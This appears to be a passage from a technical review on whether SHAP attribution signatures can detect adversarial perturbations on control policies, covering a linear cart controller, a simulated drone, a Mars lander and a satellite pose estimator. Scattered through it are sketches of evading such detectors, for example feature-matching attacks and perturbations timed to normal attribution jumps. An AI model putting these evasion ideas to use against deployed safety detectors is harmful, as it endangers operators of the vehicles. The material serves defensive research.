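The sign makes the car turn right, lowers its estimated return, and has no effect on its actual return. All three rows are correct because each measures the sign's effect on a different quantity.

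Attributions of the predicted value are a risky choice for a detector because they can stay the same when an attack changes the action. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues consider a tic-tac-toe agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so the value function is zero everywhere and so is every attribution, even when the agent must block a particular square to avoid losing. An attacker could win by showing this agent a different drawn position so that it blocks the wrong square, and the value attributions would still all be zero.

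The opposite error is also possible. In one of their grid worlds, the best action is always to go north, yet the row coordinate has a value attribution of −0.5 in the first state because knowing the row lowers the predicted return from 8.5 to 8. A false row coordinate would change the value attributions, but the agent would still go north.

Attributions of the return are closest to what an operator cares about, but they are hard to use in a detector. Each value of $v(S)$ requires the expected return of an altered policy, which usually means simulating many episodes. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the amount of computation this takes. *BXRL* (2026) describes the resulting method, FastSVERL, as a learned model that spreads the computation over many states and introduces some approximation error. Even with a faster method, the episodes have to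 start from the true state, and under attack the detector has only the false one.

The remaining option is to explain the action, which requires only the policy and a background set. But action attributions measure each input's influence on the command, not the harm an attack does. At the first junction, an attack that reversed the arrow would change the action attributions without harming the car.

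### What the policy does without a feature

The formulas above average over states in which the known features have their current values. Most SHAP software instead fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones. If the car's policy uses only the arrow, the software's method gives the arrow an attribution of 0.5 and the distance 0. The conditional averages give each 0.25, because in the states the car visits, the distance identifies the turn as well as the arrow does.

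Beechey and colleagues mostly prefer the conditional version because the other one queries the policy on combinations that never occur, such as a right arrow with 2 miles. But both versions have problems in a detector. Conditional attributions can react to an attack on a feature that the policy ignores, which would be a false alarm for an operator who cares only about harm. They are also undefined for feature values that never occur under the policy, and an attacked observation may contain such values. An estimator would have to extrapolate there, so the signature would depend partly on the extrapolation method.

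The 2025 paper defines attributions for continuous actions but includes no worked example. A simple controller is enough to show what information they can give a detector.

### A linear controller

Take a cart on a rail, with position $p$ and velocity $v$, and a controller that pushes it back towards the centre with force

$$u=-1.0\,p-2.0\,v .$$

Let the background average be zero for both features. At $p=2.0$ and $v=0.5$, adding the position changes the force by −2.0 and adding the velocity changes it by −1.0, in either order. The attributions are therefore (−2.0, −1.0), which sum to the command, −3.0. Now suppose an attacker adds 0.3 to the reported position.

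| Situation | True position | Reported position | Velocity | Attributions | Command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | (−2.0, −1.0) | −3.0 |
| Attack | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.5 | (−2.3, −1.0) | −3.3 |
| No attack, cart further out | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.5 | (−2.3, −1.0) | −3.3 |

The attack produces exactly the same signature as a genuine state with $p=2.3$, so a detector that receives only the signature must flag both or neither.

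If the attacker keeps adding 0.3, the cart comes to rest where the reported position is zero, which is 0.3 to one side of the true centre. The attack has succeeded, but both attributions are zero, so the signature is the same as for a cart at rest at the true centre.

The same thing happens with any number of features and commands. Let command $k$ be $u_k=c_k+\sum_i W_{ki}x_i$. Replacing a background value $b_i$ by $x_i$ changes the command by $W_{ki}(x_i-b_i)$, whichever other features are present. Averaging over orders of arrival therefore changes nothing, and averaging over the background set only replaces $b_i$ by its mean $\bar b_i$:

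$$\phi_{ki}(x)=W_{ki}(x_i-\bar b_i),\qquad \phi_{ki}(x+\delta)=\phi_{ki}(x)+W_{ki}\delta_i .$$

This is the formula for the last hidden layer of a classifier, with sensor readings in place of neurons. If $x+\delta$ could be observed without an attack, so could its signature.

Extra commands don't help. A policy with 8 features and 2 commands produces 16 attributions, but each feature's two attributions always have the same ratio, $W_{1i}/W_{2i}$, so the 16 numbers are the 8 features on two scales. A feature with zero weight for every command disappears from the signature, but attacking it wouldn't change any command.

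Attributions also don't make the attack larger relative to normal variation. If position normally has a standard deviation of 1.5, the attack's shift of 0.3 is 0.2 standard deviations. The attribution of position has the same standard deviation and shifts by the same amount, so its shift is also 0.2 standard deviations. A different weight would scale the shift and the standard deviation by the same factor.

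Using conditional averages changes the attributions but not the result. If position and velocity are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation −0.5, the attributions are (−1.125, −1.875) before the attack and (−1.275, −2.025) after it. The attack now changes both attributions, but the unattacked state with position 2.3 again has the same attributions as the attacked one.

### Why the signature adds no information

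Part of this result holds for every deterministic policy, linear or not. With a fixed policy, a fixed background set and an exact or deterministic calculation such as DeepSHAP, the signature is a function $g$ of the reported observation $\hat x$. Suppose a detector $D$ flags signatures. Then $D(g(\hat x))$ is also a detector of observations, and it has the same true and false positive rates. The best detector that uses observations must therefore be at least as good as the best one that uses signatures. In information theory this is the data-processing inequality,

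$$I(A;g(\hat x))\le I(A;\hat x),$$

where $A$ records whether there is an attack and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A calculation that includes random sampling, such as an estimate from randomly chosen feature sets, only adds noise that is unrelated to the attack.

As with classifiers, a signature can still make attacks easier to learn to spot from limited data. Suppose an attacker uses FGSM with budget $\epsilon$ on a linear image policy. Without the weights, the pixel changes look like random noise. The attributions multiply each pixel by its weight, so every one of them moves in the same direction, by $|w_i|\epsilon$. A detector trained on pixels would have to learn thousands of weights before it could find that pattern. (In this case, the sum of the shifts is just the change in the command, so a detector could get much of the benefit from the command alone.)

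Testing for such a benefit again means training the same detector without the attributions, here on the observations and commands. A detector that also uses past observations or commands has more information than $\hat x$ provides, so it can distinguish cases that no function of $\hat x$ can. A signature whose background set contained the last few seconds of flight would also have this advantage, but the extra information would come from those seconds, which a detector could use directly.

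### No classes, no gaps between clusters

The argument for classifiers depends on normal signatures clustering by class, but the cart's signatures don't form clusters. The attribution of position changes continuously as the cart moves from one side to the other, and an attack replaces one normal signature with another.

The premise that a wrong output rests on an unusual mix of features also fails for the cart. An attacked photograph of a car still shows wheels, which are inconsistent with the label "cat". The cart has only one position reading, and at any single moment there is no other input for it to conflict with.

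Adding a second position sensor restores the contradiction. With $u=-0.5p_1-0.5p_2-2v$, the two sensors get nearly equal attributions on normal observations. If an attacker can change only the first sensor, the attributions differ, and a detector can flag the difference. It could also detect the change without SHAP values, by subtracting one reading from the other.

A nonlinear policy can make such a mismatch more conspicuous. Suppose the two sensors normally agree to within 0.1, and training has left the policy with an extra term:

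$$u=-0.5p_1-0.5p_2-2v+5\max(0,\;p_1-p_2-0.1).$$

The extra term is zero on all normal data, so nothing in training would have corrected it. These are the attributions against a single background sample at zero:

| Observation | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Attribution of $p_1$ | Attribution of $p_2$ | Attribution of $v=0.5$ | Command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors agree | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.75 | −5.75 | −1.0 | −3.00 |
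| Ordinary sensor error | 2.1 | 2.0 | 3.95 | −6.00 | −1.0 | −3.05 |
| Attack | 2.3 | 2.0 | 4.85 | −6.00 | −1.0 | −2.15 |

The attack changes the reading three times as much as the ordinary error does, but it changes $p_1$'s attribution 5.5 times as much (1.10 instead of 0.20). The weakness that makes the attack effective therefore also makes it easier to detect. Still, flagging any difference above 0.1 between the sensors would work perfectly here, so the attributions are convenient but add no information.

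The first row also illustrates the objection to impossible inputs. Its large attributions, 3.75 and −5.75, arise because the calculation pairs a reading of 2.0 from one sensor with a background value of 0 from the other. This pair never occurs, and it strongly activates the extra term even when there is no attack.

Some policies do have something like classes. A drone that has to pass a pole may learn to go firmly left or firmly right, and its signatures may then form two clusters. But clusters alone aren't enough to detect an attack, because if the attacker shows the drone an ordinary image from the other side of the pole, the signature lands inside the other cluster and not between the two. A nonlinear policy helps a detector only when the false observation is abnormal and the policy responds to it abnormally, which is most likely with camera images.

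### How reliable the values are for trained policies

A trained network's SHAP values are also estimates, so a detector's designer needs to know how accurate they are. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues tested them on a simulated lunar lander and five simulated robots, all with continuous actions. They used KernelSHAP, which switches off random sets of features by replacing them with background data, then fits a weighted linear model to the resulting actions. The linear model's coefficients are the estimated SHAP values.

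To build background sets, they recorded ten episodes of each agent and reduced the recording to between 1 and 100 observations, either by random sampling or by k-means clustering, which groups similar observations and keeps the centre of each group. They then computed SHAP values for 1,000 observations and compared them with values from a background set of 1,000 observations.

The table gives the typical error, in standard deviations of the action, with ten background points, calculated from the fitted curves. The last column is from a separate experiment, described below.

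| Task | Features | Action components | Error, sampling | Error, clustering | Correlation of importance with return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.83 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.91 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.07 | −0.04 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.69 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 0.07 | 0.04 | −0.53 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.56 |

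With sampling, the error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of points, as it does for most averages. Clustering gives a lower error on every task. On Swimmer, nearly 100 sampled points are needed to match ten cluster centres. Engelhardt and colleagues conclude that five or more points are enough, because the error is then well below the normal spread of the SHAP values. They find this surprising for policies with so many features.

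Their standard suits someone who wants to read an explanation. A detector can tolerate a larger error if the error is the same every time. In the linear case, a poor background set shifts all signatures by the same constant, which doesn't affect a detector trained with that set. But if the set changed after training and its average cart position moved from 0 to 0.3, the attribution of position would rise by 0.3 in every state, which is as large as the effect of the attack.

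The comparison also doesn't test the effect of dependence between features, because the reference values come from the same method, which doesn't account for it. All the background data come from episodes of well-trained agents, so the results may not hold in the unfamiliar states an attacked agent can reach.

KernelSHAP would be too slow to run during control. On the larger tasks, 1,000 observations took hours of computing time. Even one hour would mean 3.6 seconds per observation, and a drone that acts 20 times a second would issue 72 commands in that time. DeepSHAP needs much less computation, but this experiment didn't test it.

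#### Importance and return

In the separate experiment, Engelhardt and colleagues tested whether the features with large SHAP values are the ones the agent needs. They defined a feature's importance as its average absolute SHAP value, scaled by the spread of each action component and averaged over the components. They then fixed one feature at a time at its average value, ran the agent for 100 episodes and recorded the return. If the agent needs the more important features, fixing them should lead to lower returns, so importance and return should have a strong negative correlation.

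It is strongly negative for Swimmer and the lunar lander, and moderately negative for Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, it is practically zero because hiding any feature makes the return collapse. Agents trained from the start without one feature did much better, with returns of at least about 3,000 in most cases, compared with 3,660 for the agent given every feature. The collapse therefore comes largely from the trained policy, not the task.

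*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes this kind of test as common and notes that it should work in both directions. Removing high-scoring features should hurt the agent, and removing low-scoring ones should make little difference. Hopper fails the second part of the test. Recordings of the other robots show why a low score can mislead. In the worst cases, a feature with a small average effect on the action kept the robot from falling over.

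A detector that ignores features with small attributions could therefore miss a dangerous attack. The experiment doesn't prove that it would, since hiding a feature for a whole episode is a much larger change than a small perturbation. But in tasks where a slightly wrong torque can topple the robot, the size of an attribution is a poor guide to how much damage an attack on that feature can do.

#### Sharp changes over time

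Engelhardt and colleagues also warn against reading too much into sudden jumps in attribution. Swimmer moves by swinging its joints back and forth. In their recording, the sideways velocity of its tip has a large positive attribution for one joint until about step 10, then a large negative one until about step 25, when it turns positive again. The sign changes because the command itself reverses, not because the feature has begun to work against the motion. The feature contributes strongly in the direction of whatever the command is at the time.

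The efficiency property makes such jumps unavoidable. Between two steps, the changes in the attributions must add up to the change in the command:

$$\sum_i\big(\phi_i(x_{t+1})-\phi_i(x_t)\big)=\mu(x_{t+1})-\mu(x_t).$$

A detector that flags sudden changes in attributions would raise an alarm on every stroke of a swimmer that isn't under attack. It would have to learn which changes are part of normal motion, and an attacker could then try to time a perturbation to coincide with one.

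### Limits on how far attributions can move

If a small perturbation can change attributions only slightly, they are more reliable as explanations but less useful for detecting adversarial inputs. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) provides theory of this kind, though for a different purpose. Its method computes SHAP values during training and uses them to weight each state feature when the actor compares two states, so a perturbation that drastically changed the SHAP values would also disturb training.

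They explain the critic's value estimate, not the action. The critic is a kernel model, which estimates a state's value from its similarity to a list of stored states. The theory assumes:

1. For each true state, the attacker always shows the same false state, from a limited set of nearby ones.
2. The similarity measure is a product of one bounded factor per feature, and changes smoothly with the state.
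3. The critic's weights, the states and the attributions are all bounded.

A lemma establishes that the SHAP values are stable, and a theorem then limits the effect on the return. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance between a true state and a false one, the version that fills in missing features without regard to the known ones is

$$\mathbb E\,|J(\pi)-J(\tilde\pi)|\le C_0\Big(2(\varepsilon M_S+\varepsilon^2M_\phi)+M_S^2\,d\sqrt{M^d(\delta_V^2+M_V\delta_\psi)}\Big).$$

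$J(\pi)$ and $J(\tilde\pi)$ are the expected returns without and with the perturbation, and $d$ is the number of features. The constants $M_S$, $M_\phi$, $M_V$ and $M$ bound the states, the attributions, the critic and the factors of the similarity measure. The terms $\delta_V$ and $\delta_\psi$ measure how much the perturbation changes the critic and its description of a state. The right-hand side shrinks to zero as the perturbation does.

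The bound is hard to evaluate numerically because the constant $C_0$ is unspecified. The factor $M^d$ has no effect if $M=1$, as it is for the common Gaussian similarity measure, but with $M=1.1$ and the 105 features of their version of Ant, it is about 22,000. The theorem is best read as showing that small enough perturbations have small effects, without predicting how small those effects are.

Their experiments support the claim that the trained policies are stable, but not that they are stable under attack. On a pendulum task, adding random noise with a variance of 0.01 lowered the average return of one version from −139.8 to −153.4. They did not use the SHAP values to detect anything.

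A comparable limit for action attributions is easy to derive. Suppose a perturbation of size $\epsilon$, measured by its largest coordinate, can change the policy's output by at most $L\epsilon$. With a fixed background set, every $v(S)$ then changes by at most $L\epsilon$. A SHAP value is an average of differences between two such terms, so

$$|\phi_i(x+\delta)-\phi_i(x)|\le 2L\epsilon .$$

For the cart, $L=3$ and $\epsilon=0.3$, which limits the shift to 1.8. The shift was 0.3. Making a policy smoother lowers $L$, which makes attacks weaker but also harder to detect in the attributions.

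A detector would benefit more from a guarantee that every harmful attack moves the signature by some minimum amount. Efficiency provides a weak version of this guarantee. If an attack changes the command by $\Delta u$, at least one of the $n$ attributions must move by at least $|\Delta u|/n$. For a change of 0.3, that minimum is 0.15 with two features but only 0.00003 with 10,000 pixels.

Even a strong guarantee of this kind would not be enough, because both limits compare the attacked signature with the signature of the true observation, which the detector never receives. The detector can only judge whether a signature is unusual among normal signatures, and in the cart example an attacker could move the signature any distance while keeping it normal.

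### Policies that output action tokens

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output commands for a robot. Some of them divide the range of each action component into bins and pick a bin the way a language model picks its next word. Each component then has a label and a probability for every bin, as in a classifier, so attributions can explain the probability of the chosen bin.

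Unlike "cat" and "car", however, these labels have an order. Suppose 256 bins cover yaw rates from −1 to 1 radian per second. Each bin is about 0.008 radians per second wide, so a perturbation that moves the command to the next bin changes the label but hardly changes the turn. Counting every changed token as one successful attack would exaggerate the harm of these small shifts and give a 60-bin shift no extra weight. Neighbouring bins also represent nearly the same action, chosen for nearly the same images, so their SHAP signatures probably merge into a continuous band. An action component with two distinct settings, such as a gripper that is either open or closed, is more likely to produce separate clusters.

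Token probabilities do contain more than a single real-valued command. If bin $k$ stands for the yaw rate $a_k$ and has probability $p_k$, the average command is $\sum_k p_k a_k$. Shapley values are linear, so the attributions of the average command follow from those of the probabilities:

$$\phi_i\Big(\sum_k a_k p_k\Big)=\sum_k a_k\,\phi_i(p_k).$$

The reverse isn't possible. A model that puts all its probability on flying straight has the same average command, zero, as one that splits it evenly between a hard left and a hard right. An attack that splits the probability between two distant bins could therefore show up in the token signature but not in the signature of the average. It would also show up in the probabilities, which a detector can read without computing any attributions.

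When a model produces the tokens one after another, each token also depends on the earlier ones. If an attack changes the first token, the second may change even if the image has no further influence on it. The designer has to decide whether earlier tokens count as features. If they don't, the image's attributions will include effects that passed through a token the attacker had already changed.

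## Direct tests of SHAP detectors on control policies

SHAP values contain no information beyond the policy's inputs, but they might still make it easier to learn to detect attacks from limited data, and only experiments can show whether they do. Two studies from Nabil Aouf's group at City, University of London, trained SHAP-based detectors on policies with continuous actions. Hickling and colleagues (2022, revised 2023) used the simulated drone described earlier, and the second study used a simulated Mars lander. Both report accuracies of 90% or more.

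### The drone and its obstacle course

The drone flies through a simulated arena towards one of two goals, both 20 metres ahead and 5 metres off the centre line. At each step, the policy receives five successive depth images and the goal's distance and bearing. It outputs two numbers between −1.5 and 1.5. One sets the forward speed, and the other is multiplied by 30 to give a yaw rate between −45 and 45 degrees per second.

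During training, Hickling and colleagues added an artificial potential field, a hand-written rule that adjusts the policy's commands to steer the drone towards the goal and away from nearby obstacles. The rule requires the obstacles' positions. On a validation course, the drone completed 97% of its flights with the rule and 80% without it.

Hickling and colleagues then attacked the depth images with white-box BIM for five consecutive steps, starting at random moments, and the completion rate fell to 35%. They report this as a drop of 62 percentage points from 97%. But they had switched off the obstacle aid, to represent a drone that can't identify obstacles under attack, so the fair baseline is 80% and the drop is 45 points. The 80% may not be an exact match either, because they list it for an agent trained without the aid, while the agent they attacked seems to have been trained with it.

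The size of the perturbations is also unclear. The chosen setting was $\epsilon=1$ with 20 iterations, where 1 appears to mean one grey level out of 255. The depth scale runs from 0 to 100 metres, so one level is about 0.39 metres. The paper's formula for BIM has no clipping step, and without one, 20 iterations could change a pixel by up to 20 levels, or nearly 8 metres. That is a large error in distance on a 20-metre course, even if a person would hardly notice the change in the image.

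### The 33% criterion and its ceiling

To compare attack settings, Hickling and colleagues count an attack as successful if it changes the yaw output by at least 1, which is a third of the output's range, or 30 degrees per second. The threshold is the same for every clean command, so tiny changes to a command near zero don't count.

By this criterion, the success rate in any setting was at most 61.1% according to the caption of the paper's results figure, or 68% according to the text. The rate peaked at $\epsilon=5$ and fell for larger perturbations. Against a classifier, the same methods often succeed nearly 100% of the time.

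Part of the gap comes from the success criterion. A policy still outputs a yaw rate when its image is ruined, and that output may be close to the original by chance. If the clean output is 0, every attacked output between −1 and 1 counts as a failed attack, which is two-thirds of the range. If the clean output is 1.5, only outputs above 0.5 count as failures, which is one-third. If the clean and attacked outputs were independent and spread evenly over the range, the attack would succeed in $(2/3)^2$, or 44%, of cases. An attack that only scrambled the command would therefore achieve most of the 61% success rate.

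The policy also resists some attacks, because the attacker perturbs only the depth image and the true bearing still steers the drone towards the goal. With the goal straight ahead, the attack had more effect as the obstacle got closer, changing the yaw rate by 25 degrees per second at 3 metres, 31 at 2.5, 53 at 2 and 62 at 1.5. At 1 metre it had no effect, perhaps because the obstacle filled the image and left no edges to exploit. The change at 3 metres counts as a failed attack, although it would turn the drone by 25 degrees in a second.

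### Three detectors for the drone

Hickling and colleagues tried three networks as detectors. They used attributions for the yaw rate only, because the forward speed stayed near its maximum throughout each flight.

The first was a fully connected network like the one Fidel and colleagues used for classifiers. It classified 56% of inputs correctly in a preliminary test, where guessing would get 50%.

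The second detector was a convolutional network, the usual choice for images. DeepSHAP scored every pixel in the five depth images, and the detector received the scores as five pictures, with positive and negative values in different colours. Hickling and colleagues expected the values to be high along the edges of obstacles in normal pictures, and where the attack had added noise in attacked ones.

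The third was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. Its attributions came from the policy's smallest layer that depends only on the depth images, a hidden layer of 48 neurons. The detector used attributions from ten successive time steps to check for a sudden change in how the policy made decisions.

| Detector | What DeepSHAP scores | Time to compute the scores | Test accuracy |
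| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | Pixels | 13.14 s | 56% |
| Convolutional | 163,840 pixel values | 13.33 s | 80% |
| Recurrent | 48 neurons, over 10 steps | 0.019 s | 90% |

The recurrent detector's accuracy was 91% in validation, which is the figure in the abstract.

The pixel attributions are too slow to use during flight. At 1.5 metres per second, the drone needs about 14 seconds to reach the goal, and computing the pixel attributions for one decision takes roughly as long, or about 21 seconds according to the text. The hidden-layer attributions add 0.019 seconds to the 0.056 that the policy itself needs, and the detector adds 0.001. If the three run one after another, the system can make about 13 decisions per second instead of 18. That is fast enough for many drones, though an onboard computer might be slower than the one used here.

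The accuracies are harder to interpret. The convolutional detector was tested on a normal and an attacked version of each of 1,000 states, so half of the inputs were attacked. This pairing is good practice because a detector can't succeed by recognising scenes where attacks are common. But Hickling and colleagues report only the combined accuracy, without separating missed attacks from false alarms. If the recurrent detector's test was also balanced, an accuracy of 90% is compatible with any false positive rate from 0 to 20%. At 13 decisions per second, a 20% rate would mean two or three false alarms every second.

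They suggest that the convolutional detector stopped at 80% because about 39% of the attacks hardly changed the command, and so hardly changed the attributions. On a balanced test, a detector that caught exactly the 61.1% of attacks that succeeded and raised no false alarms would indeed have an accuracy of just over 80%. But the recurrent detector's accuracy was 90% on a balanced test, so it must have caught at least 80% of the attacked inputs, including about half of those that changed the command too little to count as successful. Either weak attacks do leave a trace in the hidden layer, or the convolutional detector had other problems.

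### Memory, layers and training data

The experiments in the table don't support the conclusion that the classifier method fails on policies, or that memory fixes it.

The fully connected detector was a poor copy of the classifier method. Fidel and colleagues' detector received 640 numbers from the last hidden layer, but the drone version must have used pixels, because its attributions took about as long to compute as the convolutional detector's. If its first layer had 256 units, as in Fidel and colleagues' detector, that layer would have about 42 million weights, compared with about 164,000 in theirs. A network that size could easily fail to learn from a few thousand states, even if the attributions were informative. The natural test would have been a fully connected detector on the 48 hidden-layer attributions from a single step, but Hickling and colleagues don't report one.

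The comparison between the other two detectors is also confounded, because they differ in the layer they use, the length of their history, and the amount of training they had. The convolutional detector trained for 10 epochs on 4,000 states, and the recurrent one for 1,000 epochs on 15,000 samples of each type. They were almost equal on validation data, at 90% and 91%, but the convolutional detector dropped to 80% in flights through the validation course. That drop looks like a failure to generalise, which more varied training data might have fixed without adding memory.

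All the policy's hidden features have some memory. The 48-neuron layer is recurrent and summarises five depth images at each step, so a ten-step window covers 14 images, whereas the convolutional detector received attributions for five.

If the longer history did help, it may have done so by letting the detector pool weak evidence from several attacked states, rather than by revealing a sudden change. Hickling and colleagues generated a normal and an attacked example at every step of the training flights, but they don't explain how they assembled these into windows of ten. An attacked window may have contained ten attacked states. If a detector classifies single states with 70% accuracy and its errors are independent, a majority vote over ten states, with ties broken at random, would be right 90% of the time. Errors on successive images are not really independent, so the benefit would be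 smaller. In the attacked flights, however, the perturbation lasted only five steps, so at least half of every window would have been clean. The 90% accuracy may not apply to windows like those.

Hickling and colleagues checked that the attributions make sense in a normal flight. The bearing's attribution follows the bearing, always turning the drone back towards the goal, while the depth image's attribution rises when an obstacle is in the way. The sum of the two attributions matches the yaw command except for a constant gap, which Hickling and colleagues interpret as the policy's natural tendency to turn slightly left. By the efficiency property, the gap is the average yaw command over the background set, so a background set with more right turns would have produced a different gap for the same policy.

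### The Mars lander

Wang and Aouf (2024), in *Efficient adversarial attacks detection for deep reinforcement learning-based autonomous planetary landing GNC*, applied the approach to a simulated landing in Jezero Crater on Mars. The lander's only sensor is a 24-by-24-pixel camera. The policy takes the current and previous colour images, reduces them to 16 features, and outputs a thrust along each of three axes. Three separately trained networks control successive stages of the descent, with handovers at 400 and 30 metres. Without an attack, all 300 test landings succeeded, meaning that the lander touched down within 5 metres of the target at less than 2 metres per second.

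The detector's input is a 3-by-16 matrix of attributions, one for each pair of thrust and feature. Wang and Aouf computed the attributions with DeepSHAP, using a background set of 1,000 states. They trained an LSTM on 80% of 30,000 normal and 30,000 attacked signatures, and it classified 97.16% of the rest correctly. All the attacks used FGSM, divided equally among five perturbation sizes.

Wang and Aouf's final experiment was more demanding than the drone test because the detector ran while the attack was affecting the flight. They simulated 30 landings for each perturbation size. Each attack began at a random step and lasted 30 steps or until touchdown.

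| Perturbation size | Detection accuracy | Successful landings out of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 84.0% | 30 (100%) |
| 5/255 | 98.94% | 12 (40%) |
| 10/255 | 99.39% | 6 (20%) |
| 15/255 | 99.76% | 1 (3.33%) |
| 20/255 | 99.64% | 0 (0%) |

The printed average for successful landings is 48.67%, but the rows add up to 49 landings out of 150, or 32.67%. The average detection accuracy of 96.35% matches the rows.

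The detector was least accurate when the attack was harmless, so its low accuracy there matters less to an operator who cares about crashes. An alarm at 1/255 would be correct, but the landing would have succeeded without the alarm.

This pattern may not hold for other attacks. FGSM takes one crude step, and an attack designed to cause long-term harm might make the lander crash with perturbations of 1/255, where the detector is weak. The sample is also small, so even if all 30 landings succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%.

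Accuracy here covers every image in the landing, including those outside the attack, and Wang and Aouf don't state what proportion was attacked. If a landing took 188 steps and 30 of them were attacked, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 84%, the same as this one did at 1/255. At 15/255 the detector made errors on only 0.24% of all images, so it can't have raised many false alarms on clean ones. Clean images should be no harder to recognise when the attack is weaker, so nearly all of the errors at 1/255 were probably missed attacks. Depending on how long the landings were, the detector could have missed anywhere from a modest share of these attacks to nearly all of them. In the earlier test on stored signatures, it made too few errors to have missed more than about 28% of the weakest attacks.

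The low false alarm rate is the best result in either study. In many of these flights, a strong attack had pushed the lander off course, and any images after the attack would have been clean but unfamiliar. If the detector had flagged everything unfamiliar, it would have been less accurate. But it is unclear how often the detector received such images, because some of the attacks must have lasted until touchdown.

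### A recurrent network with no history

Both groups of experimenters used an LSTM. Wang and Aouf mention that an LSTM can retain information from earlier time steps, but theirs reads three rows of attributions from a single time step, one for each thrust direction. The order of the rows has no meaning. Wang and Aouf justify the design by suggesting that an attack affects all three outputs together and that an LSTM can learn how the outputs depend on each other, though an ordinary fully connected network could learn that too.

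The detector therefore uses one time step at a time, although the policy's input at each step includes the previous image. Its success weakens the case that a policy's detector needs a long history. It reached 97% with 48 numbers from a single step, while the drone's recurrent detector happens to receive the same number at each of ten steps. But the drone and lander studies used different attacks, policies and images, so this doesn't prove that history is useless for the drone. Measuring the value of history would require training the same detector on the same attributions, once with one step and once with ten.

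Wang and Aouf also seem to have trained a single detector for all three networks. The fifth feature of the high-altitude network has no particular relation to the fifth feature of the low-altitude one, so the detector had to learn three kinds of normal signature without an input identifying which one applied. That makes its accuracy more impressive, but it would also let an attacker use signatures that are normal at one altitude and wrong at another.

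### The missing comparisons

Neither study compared SHAP signatures with the raw features they came from. The lander's 48 attributions are a function of 16 feature values, and the drone's 48 attributions at each step depend only on 48 activations and the distance and bearing of the goal. Training the same LSTMs on these values instead would have required no new simulations and no DeepSHAP calculations. Hickling and colleagues argue that without SHAP the changes to the depth image would be too small for a convolutional network to recognise, but they report no test of this. The claim is doubtful for FGSM and BIM, which change pixels by regular amounts and can leave a pattern that networks learn easily.

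Both studies also tested each detector on the attack used to train it. The drone study used BIM for both training and testing, and the lander study used FGSM at the same five sizes for both. The detectors could have learned features specific to one attack. Random noise of the same size would have been a useful control, as would blur or dust on the lens, since these occur on real cameras without an attacker.

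Neither detector was tested against an attacker who knew about it. Hickling and colleagues leave attacks on the detector to future work. The feature-matching attack described earlier for classifiers would also apply to the lander. The attacker would adjust the 3,456 colour values in the two camera images until their 16 features match those of a normal scene that calls for the wrong thrust. The drone's recurrent detector would be somewhat harder to fool, because the attacker would need ten successive signatures that are consistent with each other.

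Neither study measured whether detection prevents crashes. The drone's algorithm includes an instruction to stop when the detector raises an alarm, but the 35% completion rate comes from flights without it. Wang and Aouf let the policy keep controlling the flight from the perturbed images after an alarm. Both papers list recovering the correct action as future work.

### A related test with real images

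*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (Wang, Aouf and colleagues, 2023) describes a third experiment by the same group, on a network that estimates a satellite's position and orientation from a camera image. The network is intended for a spacecraft approaching the satellite. It isn't a policy, but its outputs are continuous and a guidance system could act on them directly. Unlike the other two studies, this one includes a test on photographs from a real camera.

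The network outputs nine numbers, three for position and six for orientation. For each output, Wang and colleagues computed attributions for a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, and they trained an LSTM to read the resulting 9-by-1,000 signature one row at a time. The attack was again FGSM, with $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. On three simulated approaches, the LSTM's accuracy was at least 99.96% for every $\epsilon$ except 0.01, where it ranged from 96.94% to 99.02%.

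For the test on real images, they photographed a one-ninth-scale model of the satellite and replaced the background with black. They had trained the detector only on computer-generated images. Its accuracy on the photographs was 100% when $\epsilon$ was 0.1 or more, 98.44% at 0.05, and 90.44% at 0.01.

The published averages again do not match the individual results. Wang and colleagues report averages of 99.21% for simulated images and 96.29% for real ones, but the individual results average 99.52% and 97.78%. The abstract of the journal version (Wang, Aouf and colleagues, 2025), which has the same title, repeats the published averages.

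These results show that a SHAP detector can still work when photographs replace rendered images, at least when the object is familiar and the background is blank. They don't show that it would detect a physical attack, because the perturbations were added digitally after the photographs were taken. The proportion of attacked images may also have been high. Attacks started with a probability of 0.2 and lasted ten frames. If that probability applied to every unattacked frame, more than 70% of the frames were attacked, and a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored over 70%.

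In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues connected the network to a simple guidance rule and checked whether the spacecraft missed its target. The weakest attacks, with $\epsilon=0.01$, were again harmless and never caused a miss, even over 20 frames. But the size of a perturbation is an unreliable guide to harm, even for a single attack method. Across combinations of starting distance and duration, attacks with $\epsilon=0.05$ caused ten misses, while attacks with $\epsilon=0.1$ caused only two.

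This experiment is also the clearest case of the missing baseline. Wang and colleagues describe a network in which a single linear layer connects the 1,000 neurons to the nine outputs. By the earlier formula for linear layers, each of the nine rows contains the same 1,000 activations, shifted and rescaled by fixed weights. The relationships between rows that the LSTM is supposed to learn are therefore the same for every image, attacked or not. A detector given only the 1,000 activations would have all the information in the 9,000 attributions.

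### Later work

No one seems to have directly tested a SHAP detector on a control policy for drones or driving since the lander study, and no independent group appears to have repeated either experiment. It is less certain whether such a test exists for power grids or radio networks.

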